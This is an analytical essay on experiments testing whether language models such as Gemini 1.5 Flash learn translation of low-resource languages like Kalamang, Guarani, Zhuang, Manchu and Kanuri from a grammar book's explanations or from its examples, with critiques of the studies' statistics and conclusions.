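Visser's book sets its examples and word pairs apart from the running text, so Aycock and colleagues could extract them into one file and leave the explanations in another. The examples came to 17,858 words, or 18 per cent of the book, and the explanations to 81,268. The team then had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, translate the 100 test sentences in both directions with different parts of the book in its prompt.

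The roughly 1,200 extracted examples keep the book's three-line layout. The researchers also made two tidier versions. The reformatted glossed version puts each example on one line, with labels for the Kalamang, the gloss and the English. The version without glosses has only parallel Kalamang and English sentences in normal spelling, with *sorat* instead of *sor=at*.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang (chrF++) | Into English (chrF++) |
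|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples as printed | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Reformatted glossed examples | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

For translation into English, the examples alone did as well as the whole book, and leaving them out lowered the score by about 7 points. For translation into Kalamang, leaving out the examples lowered the score by 11.8 points, and leaving out the explanations lowered it by 3.6. The examples are clearly the better use of a limited prompt.

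### Does the rest of the book add 0.7 points or 3.6?

Aycock and colleagues report that adding explanations to the parallel sentences raises the score by 0.7 when translating into Kalamang and lowers it by 0.3 when translating into English. The baselines differ because each figure compares the whole book with the version of the examples that scored best in that direction, which was the reformatted version into Kalamang and the printed version into English.

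| Whole book compared with | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Examples as printed | +3.6 | −0.3 |
| Reformatted glossed examples | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| Parallel sentences without glosses | +7.8 | +1.3 |

The choice is reasonable for someone who wants the best translations and doesn't care how the model produces them. If the tidied examples score within a point of the whole book, there is little reason to add 77,000 words to every prompt.

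The 0.7-point difference is less suitable for finding out what the explanations do, because it combines the effect of adding them with the effect of messier formatting. The whole-book prompt contains the examples as printed, so comparing it with the printed examples alone isolates the effect of the explanations, and that difference is 3.6 points. Reformatting the examples, without adding explanations, added 2.9 points for translation into Kalamang. Nobody tested a prompt that combined the explanations with the reformatted examples. It might have scored 34 or 37, and those results would lead to different conclusions.

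A difference of 3.6 points is small for a test of 100 sentences. It is slightly above the threshold of about 3 points at which nearly everyone agrees that one system is better, but that threshold is for chrF, not chrF++. The researchers don't report a test of whether the difference could be due to chance. Such a test would be easy to run because both prompts were used to translate the same sentences. A program could randomly draw 100 sentences from the test set, allowing repeats, do this thousands of times, and count how often the whole book scored higher. The researchers instead argue that the explanations helped only by supplying more of the words needed for the test.

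### Vocabulary coverage

Aycock and colleagues counted how many of the 374 distinct Kalamang test words each prompt contains. The printed examples contain 155 of them, or 41.4 per cent, and the whole book contains 171, or 45.7 per cent, so the explanations add 16 words.

The researchers then plotted the score of each of their 17 set-ups against its coverage and fitted a straight line. For translation into Kalamang, the line is:

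chrF++ = 14.38 + 0.37 × coverage in per cent

In translation into Kalamang, chrF++ scores are about 3.7 points higher for every additional ten percentage points of vocabulary coverage, and coverage accounts for 84 per cent of the variation in scores. The fitted line is similar for translation into English, where coverage accounts for 87 per cent. If there were no relationship, the chance of seeing one this strong would be far below one in a thousand. The researchers conclude that vocabulary coverage explains the whole book's small advantage and that the explanations provide no significant further benefit.

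By their own line, however, coverage explains less than half of that advantage. The whole book has 4.3 percentage points more coverage than the printed examples, which should be worth 1.6 points on chrF++. The actual difference is 3.6, and the remaining 2 points could be chance, grammar or something else. Several other prompts lie further from the line:

| Material in the prompt | Coverage | Score on the line | Actual score into Kalamang |
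|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 35.0% | 27.3 | 22.6 |
| Reformatted glossed examples | 39.3% | 28.9 | 33.7 |
| Examples as printed | 41.4% | 29.7 | 30.8 |
| Whole book | 45.7% | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Parallel sentences without glosses | 46.3% | 31.5 | 26.6 |
| Retrieved parallel sentences | 46.3% | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| Word list | 54.3% | 34.5 | 29.1 |

The retrieved sentences, up to five for each word to translate, total only about 850 words on average. They come from the same collection as the full set of parallel sentences without glosses and have the same coverage, yet they score 12.3 points higher. Evidently, it matters a great deal whether the model can find the right word in the prompt, not only whether the word is there.

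The paper says that every set-up falls within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the line. But for translation into Kalamang, the typical distance from the line is about 4 points, and a band wide enough to hold all 17 set-ups has to extend more than 7 points on either side. An effect of 3.6 points could easily go unnoticed in a band that wide.

Part of the fit also comes from three set-ups with zero coverage, which fix the bottom of the line: the zero-shot prompt, a summary of grammatical traits with no Kalamang text, and a simple program that replaces each word with its closest dictionary entry. The program isn't a Gemini prompt, and it counts as zero coverage even though its dictionary contains Kalamang words. Without these three, coverage accounts for about 57 per cent of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang, down from 84. The relationship is still clear, but other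 causes could explain much more of the variation.

For translation into English, the measure has a more basic problem. The researchers counted how many of the 395 English words in the reference translations appear in the prompt. A prompt gets credit for containing "kidney" even if it never connects the word with *kaleun*, and Gemini already knew the word "kidney". The explanations are 81,000 words of mostly English prose, so it is unsurprising that they contain 66.3 per cent of the English words. The count also looks inconsistent, because the summary of grammatical traits is another 68,000 words of English but has a listed coverage of zero. By the standard applied to the book, words such as "the" and "is" should have counted.

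In the regression, prompts that contain more of the needed words tend to get better translations, so vocabulary is a plausible source of part of the book's advantage. The regression can't rule out that the explanations add a few points, because it doesn't test their effect with vocabulary held constant. A direct test would add the 16 missing words, with their meanings, to the printed examples. If the score then rose from 30.8 to about 34.4, that would be strong evidence that vocabulary explains the difference.

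The retrieved sentences may be better evidence for the researchers' conclusion than the regression. With 850 words of retrieved text for each sentence it translated, Gemini scored 38.9 into Kalamang, 4.5 points more than with the whole book. Whatever it learned from the rules helped less than having similar sentences to draw on.

This doesn't mean that Gemini understood Kalamang better. Its translations into English with the retrieved sentences scored 33.4 on chrF++, only a point below those with the whole book. But Aycock and colleagues read seven of the translations and found that the ones made with the retrieved sentences tended to have the right words with the wrong meaning. For 'Kalamang's father's family have one hundred coconut leaf stems', Gemini wrote 'Kalamang's father is waiting for the hundredth day.' The researchers judged most of the seven translations made with the whole book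 or the examples to be largely complete in meaning. The chrF++ score shows little of this difference, which is the kind that knowledge of grammar should make.

### Why explanations alone beat no material

With only the explanations in its prompt, Gemini scored 11.6 points higher than zero-shot when translating into Kalamang and 14.8 points higher when translating into English. These gains don't prove that it learned from the rules, because the split removed only the examples that the layout sets apart, and Visser's explanations are themselves full of Kalamang words and their meanings. One passage explains that *lenget*, 'villager', comes from *leng*, 'village', and that *amkeiret*, 'birth parent', comes from *amkeit*, 'to give birth'.

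*Amkeiret* is in the test sentence about medicine for mothers who have given birth. Given only the explanations, Gemini translated that sentence as 'This is a story about a child who was born on the island.' The translation is mostly wrong, but its mention of birth may well come from a paragraph about how Kalamang forms nouns. The explanations contain 131 of the 374 Kalamang test words.

Vocabulary alone raises scores well above zero-shot. A program that replaces each word with a dictionary entry, using no grammar, scores 18.9 into Kalamang and 18.2 into English. Gemini scored 29.1 and 27.9 with only the 9,000-word word list, which was better than it did with the 81,000 words of explanation in both directions, though by just 0.4 points into English. With the explanations, its score into Kalamang was 4.7 points below the line for vocabulary coverage. One would expect a score above the line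 if Gemini had combined the vocabulary in the explanations with the rules they state.

Gemini may still have made some use of the rules. It translated the sentence about the coconut leaves as 'The Kalamang people have one hundred walorkawat', leaving the word it couldn't find untranslated and getting the structure and the number roughly right. With the whole book, it wrote 'The Kalamang people are fishing for lobsters.' A single sentence proves little, but this one shows why the explanations are hard to judge when vocabulary is low, because a translator who can't tell which word is the object can't use a rule about where the object goes.

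The explanations barely helped Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, translate into Kalamang. It scored 2.7 without any material, 3.3 with the explanations, 9.7 with the printed examples and 20.3 with the reformatted ones. The whole book didn't fit in its prompt, so the evidence on whether explanations add anything to the examples comes from Gemini alone.

### Nepali and Guarani

Aycock and colleagues checked the result on a larger test, the 1,012 sentences of FLORES, using grammars of Nepali and Paraguayan Guarani split in the same way. Gemini had almost certainly seen both languages in training.

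| Material in the prompt | Into Nepali | From Nepali | Into Guarani | From Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 42.5 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Explanations | 41.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |
| Examples | 42.5 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Whole book | 42.6 | 64.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |

The Nepali results are weak evidence either way. No part of the book changed a score by more than 0.8 points, perhaps because Gemini already knew the basic grammar. The Nepali book is also short, at fewer than 29,000 words.

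In Guarani, the explanations made translation worse by about 7 points in each direction, and the whole book did 3 to 4 points worse than its examples alone. The test used a thousand sentences, so differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. They are good evidence that adding a grammar's explanations to a prompt can make translation worse.

The researchers say these results generalise the Kalamang finding. They do in one respect, since the whole book never clearly beat the examples alone. But the examples produced a large gain in Kalamang, where the question was what caused it, and almost none in Guarani, where scores changed by −0.8 in one translation direction and +0.5 in the other. The model could already translate some Guarani and didn't need to be taught where the verb goes, so the test can't show whether explanations help a model new to the language.

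It is unclear why the explanations lowered scores. Aycock and colleagues suggest that relevant examples are generally harder to find in long prompts. That could explain why the whole book did worse than the examples alone, but not why the explanations alone did worse than an empty prompt. Perhaps 57,000 words of linguistic prose interfere with a task the model could already do. Some of the drop could also come from how answers were scored, because the scoring program keeps only the first line of each answer. Llama often failed to put its translation there when its prompt included parts of the Guarani book. The researchers report no such problem for Gemini.

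### A small model trained on the examples

If the useful information is in the examples, a model given only the examples should be able to translate as well as Gemini does with the book. Aycock and colleagues tested this with NLLB-1.3B, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights from Meta's No Language Left Behind project. They fine-tuned it on the book's parallel sentences, without glosses. The fine-tuning took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

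| System | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB, fine-tuned on the parallel sentences | 34.2 | 28.6 |
| Gemini, the same sentences in the prompt | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemini, whole book in the prompt | 34.4 | 34.4 |

NLLB came within 0.2 points of Gemini, which had the whole book, when translating into Kalamang, but fell 5.8 points short when translating into English. The paper's claim that fine-tuning "matches" long-context models therefore holds only for translation into Kalamang. Much of the gap in English is probably because Gemini writes better English than a small translation model and can guess sensible sentences from a few known words, advantages it doesn't have in Kalamang.

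NLLB improved a lot with about 400 more training pairs, reaching 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English. The researchers then tried back-translation, in which a model produces rough translations of sentences in the target language and trains on them as extra pairs. This raised the score into English by 3.0 points but lowered the score into Kalamang by 2.2, probably because the rough translations were too poor.

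NLLB's result shows that a system can score 34 into Kalamang without any grammar rules, but Gemini may have reached the same score in a different way. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to the whole collection over many passes, while Gemini has to find the relevant material in the prompt each time. With the same bare sentence pairs, Gemini scored 7.6 points lower into Kalamang. Something else in the book made up that difference, most likely the glosses, since Gemini scored 33.7 with the reformatted glossed examples.

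Based on these results, Aycock and colleagues recommend that people who want translation software for a small language collect parallel sentences before grammatical descriptions. The practical argument is good, especially for speakers' communities, which can get an hour on a graphics processor much more easily than they can run thousands of long prompts through a commercial model. But a linguist, Visser, wrote the glosses in the study's best-formatted examples. Visser had to work out what *=at* does before labelling it as an object marker, so the glossed examples already contain some of the grammar.

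### Grammatical tasks and the typological prompt

It is hard to measure a model's knowledge of grammar through translation, because missing words lower the score however well the model understands sentence structure. Aycock and colleagues therefore gave Gemini two tasks that depend on grammar more directly.

The researchers also tried another form of grammatical information, the typological features in Grambank, a database in which linguists have coded thousands of languages. Its entries record, for example, whether a language has articles (Kalamang has none), whether the subject comes before the verb (it does) and whether nouns can double to form new words (they can). The researchers turned the entries for Kalamang and English into a text of about 68,000 words. Much of the text is Grambank's definitions and its instructions to the linguists who do the coding, including what to enter if a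 grammar doesn't mention articles. Fewer than a hundred feature values describe Kalamang itself, and none of them includes a Kalamang word.

In the grammaticality test, Gemini had to choose between an original Kalamang sentence and a copy with two neighbouring words swapped, two random words swapped, or all its words shuffled. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. In English, Gemini scored at least 99 per cent on all three kinds of change.

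| Material in the prompt | Neighbouring words swapped | Random words swapped | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 56% | 57% | 54% |
| Explanations | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| Retrieved examples | 63% | 65% | 71% |
| Whole book | 62% | 70% | 76% |
| Examples as printed | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| Typological features and examples | 65% | 76% | 83% |

Given only the explanations, Gemini was hardly better at spotting a complete jumble than a single swap. Kalamang normally puts the verb last, and most shuffles of a longer sentence would break that rule. Gemini may not have known which word was the verb, so this isn't quite a fair test of whether it understood the rule. But on the two easier versions, Gemini also did 4 to 5 points worse with the whole book, which includes both the examples and the explanations, than with the examples alone. That would be surprising if it made good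 use of the explanations.

The examples could also help without teaching grammar. If several of them contain *bal se* and none contains *se bal*, Gemini can reject the second simply because it is unfamiliar. The test itself may also be flawed, since none of the researchers speaks Kalamang and they can't be sure that every altered sentence is wrong. Swapping two neighbouring words may well leave a sentence that a Kalamang speaker would accept, which would help explain why no prompt scored far above 60 per cent on that version.

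In the glossing test, Gemini received a Kalamang sentence already cut into pieces and its English translation, and had to label each piece. The test used 97 sentences (447 words) from the dictionary. The main score is the share of pieces labeled correctly.

| Method | Correct pieces | Correct whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, explanations | 21.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini, whole book | 40.1% | 31.5% |
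| Gemini, retrieved examples | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Gemini, examples as printed | 45.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemini, typological features and examples | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| Most frequent label for each piece | 44.0% | 39.7% |
| ByT5, fine-tuned on glossed examples | 40.8% | 48.6% |

Adding the explanations to the examples lowered Gemini's glossing scores by 5.3 points on pieces and 10.6 points on whole words. Glossing was the task where the explanations should have helped most, because it is close to what a reference grammar is for. Gemini also had the translation, so missing vocabulary was less of an obstacle than in the other tests.

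Aycock and colleagues conclude from the typological prompt's top scores that language models can use grammatical information for linguistic tasks if it comes in a suitable form, but the evidence is thin. Adding the typological features to the examples raised scores in the grammaticality test by 1 to 3 points, where each point is roughly one sentence out of 100. In the glossing test, it raised the score for pieces of words by 0.7 points and lowered the score for whole words by 1.2. A method that gives each piece its most frequent label came within about 2 points of the best result. The features probably do no harm on these tasks, but it is uncertain whether they help.

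The typological features made little difference to Kalamang translation either. Adding them to the printed examples raised the score from 30.8 to 31.4 into Kalamang and from 34.7 to 35.2 into English. Adding them to a fuller prompt, with the word list and all the parallel sentences, lowered the scores by 0.1 and 1.7. For Guarani they lowered the scores sharply, from 25.8 to 21.9 into Guarani and from 41.8 to 34.5 into English. The explanations and the typological features have little in common except that both are long English texts about grammar, so the length or style of the text may partly explain the lower scores.

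One result could be an exception, but it is labeled inconsistently in the paper. The main results table lists a score of 32.9 into Kalamang for the typological features with the glossed examples. An appendix gives the same setting as the features with the parallel sentences without glosses, and the prompt length of 83,987 words is exactly the sum of those two parts. If the appendix is right, the features raised the score from 26.6 to 32.9, the largest gain from grammatical information in the study, but if the main table is right, they lowered the score by 0.8. The researchers don't discuss the discrepancy.

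### One model, and no room to reason

Most of these results come from Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to Aycock and colleagues, no other family of models could take in the whole book at the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro cost too much. A stronger model might get more out of the same explanations. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 on Kalamang with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. Adding the grammar to the sentences gained 1.5 points, well within that uncertainty, while adding the sentences to the grammar gained 13.5. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations if the grammar still contained its own examples.

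The test set is small, as it is for every result on this benchmark, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the differences they report are small too. In places they are cautious, writing that their results don't show that language models are unable to understand books, only that there is no quantitative evidence of models using grammar books effectively for translation. Elsewhere they make the firmer claim that models fail to use the explanations. The cautious version is better, given that the test set has 100 sentences and the gap for translation into Kalamang is 3.6 points.

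The prompt may have made the book's explanations harder to use, because it required Gemini to put the translation on the first line and added, "Only explain your reasoning after providing the translation." The scoring program discarded everything after that line. The researchers did this because models often surround a translation with remarks that would distort the score.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece can draw on the ones before it, so reasoning that comes after the translation can't improve it. To translate 'he hits the small pig' by rule, a translator has to look up the words, put the verb last, put 'small' after the noun, attach *=at* to the end of the whole phrase and check whether a consonant changes. A person would do some of this on paper, but Gemini had to do all of it before or while writing the translation. Copying a pattern from a similar example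 takes fewer steps, so asking for the answer first favours examples over rules.

Later researchers have written prompts that let the model work through these steps. One prompt in *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), a paper on low-resource translation, supplies the dictionary entries for each word and only the grammar rules relevant to the sentence. The model is asked to find each word's meaning and part of speech, then work out how the words fit together, before writing the translation.

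Reasoning first might not have changed the Kalamang scores. According to his CV, Aycock has since found that chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, does worse at translation than self-refinement, where it drafts a translation and then improves it. But self-refinement also gives a model more than one attempt, so this finding hardly supports asking for a single immediate answer. Rerunning the split-book experiment with either method would show how much the prompt mattered. There is also separate evidence from artificial languages that models can follow grammatical rules in a prompt, which *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* presents as a direct challenge to Aycock and colleagues' conclusion.

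### The comparison with human learners

Aycock and colleagues end by comparing their results with research on human learning, which favours worked examples over unaided discovery. They liken the whole book, with its explained examples, to worked examples, and parallel sentences alone to discovery. Because the explanations added so little, they tentatively suggest that language models, unlike people, learn translation better from examples without explanations.

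They suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason. In this stage of training, chat models such as Gemini learn from requests paired with good answers. A list of Kalamang sentences with translations resembles that data much more than a chapter on clitics does. So a model may have had a lot of practice continuing a pattern of inputs and outputs, and very little turning a linguist's description into correct sentences.

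The unannotated parallel sentences were more efficient for their length than the explained book, but Gemini did not learn better from them. It scored 26.6 with the sentences and 34.4 with the book when translating into Kalamang, and 33.1 and 34.4 when translating into English.

Glosses complicate the comparison further because a glossed sentence is closer to a worked example than a bare pair is. Adding glosses to the parallel sentences raised scores for translation into Kalamang by 7.1 points for Gemini and 13.0 for Llama. For translation into English, it raised Llama's score by 1.8 points and didn't raise Gemini's. Both models therefore did much better with glossed examples, at least when translating into Kalamang, but they seemed unable to use general rules explained in prose, pages away from the sentences they apply to.

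People might struggle with that too. The research on worked examples concerns materials that teachers prepare for learners, but Visser wrote her book for linguists. Nobody has given one group of people her examples, another her explanations and a third the whole book, and then had them all translate the same 100 sentences. Tanzer had all the material at once, so his score doesn't show which part he learned from.

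## The same question in Zhuang, Manchu and Kanuri

Aycock and colleagues put all of Visser's explanations into one prompt, so the model had to find the relevant ones among 81,000 words. It may have failed to find the rules it needed, or found them but been unable to apply them. Some studies of other languages help separate these two possibilities because their prompts contain only the rules needed for a given sentence.

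### Zhuang: supplying the right rule

More than 16 million people speak Zhuang, most of them in southern China, but language models can barely use it. *Read it in Two Steps* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collects 109 grammar rules from two Chinese books on the language, one of them a basic course. Each rule is short and makes sense without the others. The rules come with 608 Zhuang words, phrases and sentences and their Chinese translations, chosen so that translating each one correctly depends on its rule. Only 176 are whole sentences.

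According to one rule, adjectives follow their nouns, so 'yellow hair' is *byoem henj*. The prompt supplies *byoem* ('hair') and *henj* ('yellow'), so the model only has to put them in the right order.

Zhang and colleagues treat finding the right rule and applying it as separate steps. To test application alone, they put the right rule in the prompt and left out the rest of the grammar. These are the chrF++ scores of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open Chinese model with 72 billion weights:

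| Material in the prompt | Into Chinese | Into Zhuang |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Word list for the sentence | 28.3 | 49.1 |
| Word list, a random rule | 29.0 | 49.3 |
| Word list, the right rule | 50.5 | 78.7 |
| Word list, two examples of the rule | 61.3 | 80.1 |
| Word list, the right rule, two examples | 68.0 | 91.0 |

The right rule raised the score by 22 points for translation into Chinese and almost 30 for translation into Zhuang, while a random rule barely changed it. Two examples helped more than the rule, though only slightly more for translation into Zhuang. Adding the rule to the examples raised the score by another 6.7 points into Chinese and 10.9 into Zhuang. In Kalamang, by contrast, adding explanations to the examples helped little or not at all.

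Some of the gain from adding the rule alone again comes from vocabulary. The word lists should prevent this, but they leave out words that the rule introduces. For 'Let her speak first', the list has 'let', 'her' and 'speak', but *sien* and *gonq*, which together express 'first', appear only in the rule. The correct translation is *Hawj de sien gangj gonq*. Without the rule, the model wrote *Hawj de gangj*, 'Let her speak', and could hardly have done better. With the rule, it wrote *Hawj de sien gonq gangj*, which has all the words but puts *gonq* too early. The gain from adding the rule to the examples is better evidence that the model uses the grammar, because two sentences that illustrate the rule will usually contain such words already.

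### Finding the rule

To test the other step, Zhang and colleagues gave each model a sentence and all 109 rules and asked which rules it needed. They also showed it one rule at a time and asked whether that rule applied. The table gives the percentage of test items for which the model's picks included the right rule, first for Zhuang items and then for Chinese ones.

| Model | All rules at once | One at a time | One at a time, as code |
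|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.8 / 49.4 | 89.4 / 84.7 | 89.6 / 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.9 / 22.9 | 69.7 / 75.8 | 82.2 / 87.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.1 / 5.2 | 55.1 / 67.9 | 68.4 / 80.3 |

The rules total about 4,400 tokens, roughly a hundredth of the length of Visser's grammar by the highest count. Even in a text this short, the best model missed the right rule about half the time. Checking one rule at a time works much better, but it takes 109 questions per sentence, and a full reference grammar would take far more. The model also picks about four rules where the test requires one.

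Failing to find the right rule lowers translation scores. With all 109 rules in its prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 42.6 into Chinese and 64.2 into Zhuang, 7.9 and 14.5 points lower than when its prompt contained only the right rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding rules is a primary bottleneck.

Their figures suggest that applying rules is about as serious a problem as finding them. When the model already had the right rule, two examples of its use raised the score by another 17.5 points for translation into Chinese and 12.3 for translation into Zhuang. The model also struggled with rules that require several operations, such as adding a word and then reordering the sentence. With the right rule in the prompt, it scored 65.6 for translation into Chinese on the easiest rules and 34.6 on the hardest.

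Translating most real sentences requires more than one rule. The team made 96 test items that need two. With both rules in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 41.7 on these items when translating into Chinese and 73.9 when translating into Zhuang. For example, 'I'll read this book for a while' should be *Gou yawj bonj saw neix yaep ndeu* in Zhuang. The model put *yaep ndeu* ('for a while') at the end, as one rule requires, but it put *neix* ('this') before the noun, although the other rule requires modifiers to follow the noun.

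### Rules written as code

Zhang and colleagues tried to help with both steps by rewriting the rules as short computer programs. One rule concerns *dwg*, 'to be'. In plain words, a simple positive statement usually leaves out *dwg*, but a negative one must include it, with *mbouj*, 'not', in front. 'He is my father' is *De daxboh gou*, and 'He is not my father' is *De mbouj dwg daxboh gou*. As code, shortened here and with the Chinese put into English, the rule looks like this:

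```
def apply_rule(sentence):
    negative = "is not" in sentence
    subject, rest = split(sentence)
    if negative:
        return translate(subject) + " mbouj dwg " + translate(rest)
    else:
        return translate(subject) + " " + translate(rest)
```

The model reads this program in the prompt, but nothing runs it, so the model has to do the work of `split` and `translate` itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the code versions from five examples. The team checked ten of these versions and found one that left out a minor detail.

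With the right rule as code, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 61.1 into Chinese and 86.7 into Zhuang, 10.6 and 8.0 points more than with the same rule in prose. The advantage shrank to 3.4 and 0.6 points when the prompt also had two examples. In the full process, where the model checks each rule in code form and then translates with the ones it picked, it scored 55.7 and 74.3. That is 13.1 and 10.1 points more than with all the rules in prose. (The paper's abstract gives the 13.1 as a gain in BLEU, an older score based on matching words, but the results table shows that it is chrF++.)

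Each code version also repeats the original rule and lists the steps for applying it, which makes the full set about seven times as long as the prose rules. These steps, rather than the code format, could easily account for much of the gain, since the prompts generally didn't ask the model to reason before answering. Nobody tested the rule with the same steps but no code.

The team also tested Kalamang, using 152 example sentences from Visser's book and treating the paragraph before each example as its rule. With a word list for the sentence, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 34.6 into English and 63.8 into Kalamang. Adding the paragraph raised this to 39.2 and 67.3, and with the code version the model scored 40.7 and 67.0. A relevant passage of Visser's prose therefore seems to help a little when the model has the words. But some of these paragraphs also hint at the translation, because they describe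 the sentence that follows. Before 'He hits this woman', for example, Visser explains that the speaker is pointing at a woman in a picture.

### Manchu: dictionary first, grammar last

Manchu was an official language of China's Qing dynasty. Few people still speak it, but scholars have produced several dictionaries and grammars. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used these resources to translate 337 Manchu sentences into English, most of them from a seventeenth-century soldier's diary.

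A program first splits each Manchu word into its stem and suffixes, then looks up those pieces in the dictionary, the collection of translated sentences and the grammar, so that the prompt contains only material relevant to the sentence. The team added one kind of material at a time, keeping the best version before adding the next. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on chrF and on SBERT, which uses a separate model to estimate how close the translation's meaning is to that of the reference.

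| Material in the prompt | chrF | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Words split into stems and suffixes | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Plus dictionary entries for the stems | 31.8 | 58.9 |
| Plus explanations of the suffixes | 32.9 | 59.8 |
| Plus common phrases from the dictionary | 32.7 | 61.1 |
| Plus ten similar sentence pairs | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| Plus excerpts from a short grammar | 33.1 | 60.7 |
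| Or from a longer grammar | 33.8 | 61.2 |
| Or from the longer grammar, with its examples | 33.8 | 60.4 |
| The last version, plus an instruction to analyse each word first | 33.1 | 59.8 |
| Or to analyse each word and then the sentence structure | 33.4 | 59.0 |

Pei and colleagues conclude that dictionaries and good examples are very helpful and that grammars hardly help. Most of the gain came from the dictionary, which raised chrF by 11 points. The ten similar sentences added 1.0 point, and ten random ones added only 0.2. The grammar excerpts changed the score by between −0.6 and +0.1, so the gap between examples and explanations is about one point, far smaller than in Kalamang.

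The team also added the grammar last, when some of its content was already in the prompt. They had counted the explanations of suffixes as part of the dictionary, although these explanations describe grammar. They raised chrF by 1.1 points, as much as the sentence pairs did. All the explanations of grammar together might have raised the score more if the team had added them earlier.

Asking GPT-4o to analyse the sentence before translating made the results slightly worse. Pei and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the analysis that carried over into the translation. The model can make such mistakes at many points in a sentence. For example, the prompt lists two readings of *tere*, which can mean 'that' or be *te-re*, a form of 'to sit'.

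Models may have been trained on some Manchu, so the team also disguised the language. They replaced each vowel with the next vowel in the alphabet and each consonant with the next consonant, which turned *amban* into *encep*. They did this to the test sentences, the dictionary and the Manchu half of each sentence pair, and left the English unchanged. Having learned *amban* in training doesn't help a model translate *encep*, but the model can still look the word up in the prompt.

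Every model tended to do a little worse on the disguised version, but only DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that had the best score on real Manchu, dropped noticeably. The models therefore relied mostly on the prompt. The disguise may even exaggerate how much they used what they had learned in training, because it also makes names unrecognisable. The disguised prompts left out the grammar excerpts, which are hard to convert because they mix Manchu and English words. So the result supports the study's findings about dictionaries and examples, but doesn't bear on grammar.

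Pei later led *Reasoning over Grammar*, which gives the model a finished analysis of each sentence instead of asking for one. It covers Xibe, whose written form is almost identical to Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers. For both, linguists have annotated sentences by marking each word's form and the word it depends on. A program turns the annotation into a series of steps. Each step joins a word to the words that depend on it, gives any grammar rule that applies and leaves a blank for the meaning of the phrase. The model fills in the blanks and then translates the whole sentence.

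For comparison, *Reasoning over Grammar* also uses prompts with the same dictionary entries and rules, but with the rules in a plain list instead of steps. Most models scored higher with the steps. The largest gain in Chintang was 11.9 chrF points, for one of Google's Gemma 4 models. The gains in Xibe were smaller, and the smallest model had mixed results. But the steps also show which words belong together, which a model given only the list has to work out. Some of the gain therefore comes from the linguists' analysis of that sentence, which nobody has for a new sentence.

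### Kanuri: asking the speakers

About 9.7 million people speak Kanuri, mainly in north-eastern Nigeria and neighbouring countries, so researchers can find speakers to judge translations, which they could not do for Kalamang. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, a team from XRI Global, an organisation that works on access to languages, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate English into Kanuri.

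The paper also gives the scores behind Google's claim about Kalamang. For translation into Kalamang, the best model in the original study scored 45.8 on chrF, the human learner (Tanzer) scored 57.0, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1. Gemini's lead over Tanzer was only about 2 points on a test of 50 sentences.

For Kanuri, the team scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981, more than 300,000 tokens long, and extracted 2,001 parallel sentences from it. They tested one prompt with the dictionary and the whole grammar, and another with the dictionary and only the extracted sentences. A linguist who knew almost no Kanuri used the dictionary and the whole grammar to translate 102 sentences. He worked out the structure of each English sentence, looked up the words and then read the sections of the grammar that seemed relevant.

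The test sentences are harder than those for Kalamang. The team wrote one set around words from the dictionary and another around terms from a glossary for aid workers, such as 'unsanitary' and 'non-verbal patients'. They expected the grammar to be more useful for the second set, because that set has less in common with the book's examples.

To judge fluency, Kanuri speakers saw two translations, one by a native speaker and one by the model or the linguist, and chose the more natural one. They didn't know who had written which. To judge accuracy, Kanuri speakers translated both back into English, and a native English speaker chose the one closer to the original. The team scaled the results so that 100 means the judges chose the native speaker's translations and the others equally often. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the dictionary sentences and the second for the aid sentences.

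| Material | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 13.6 / 16.0 | – | – |
| Dictionary and whole grammar | 17.7 / 23.4 | 8.7 / 6.9 | 21.2 / 35.3 |
| Dictionary and parallel sentences | 19.2 / 24.3 | 15.4 / 8.8 | 28.8 / 35.3 |
| Linguist, dictionary and whole grammar | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |

Removing the explanations never made the results worse, even for the aid sentences, but the differences in the judgements are very small. The published percentages and margins imply that the English speaker preferred the model's version of a dictionary sentence in about 10 of 102 cases when the model had the whole grammar and 14 when it had the parallel sentences, and preferred the linguist's version in 13. On fluency, none of the three beat the native speaker in more than about 7 of 102 cases.

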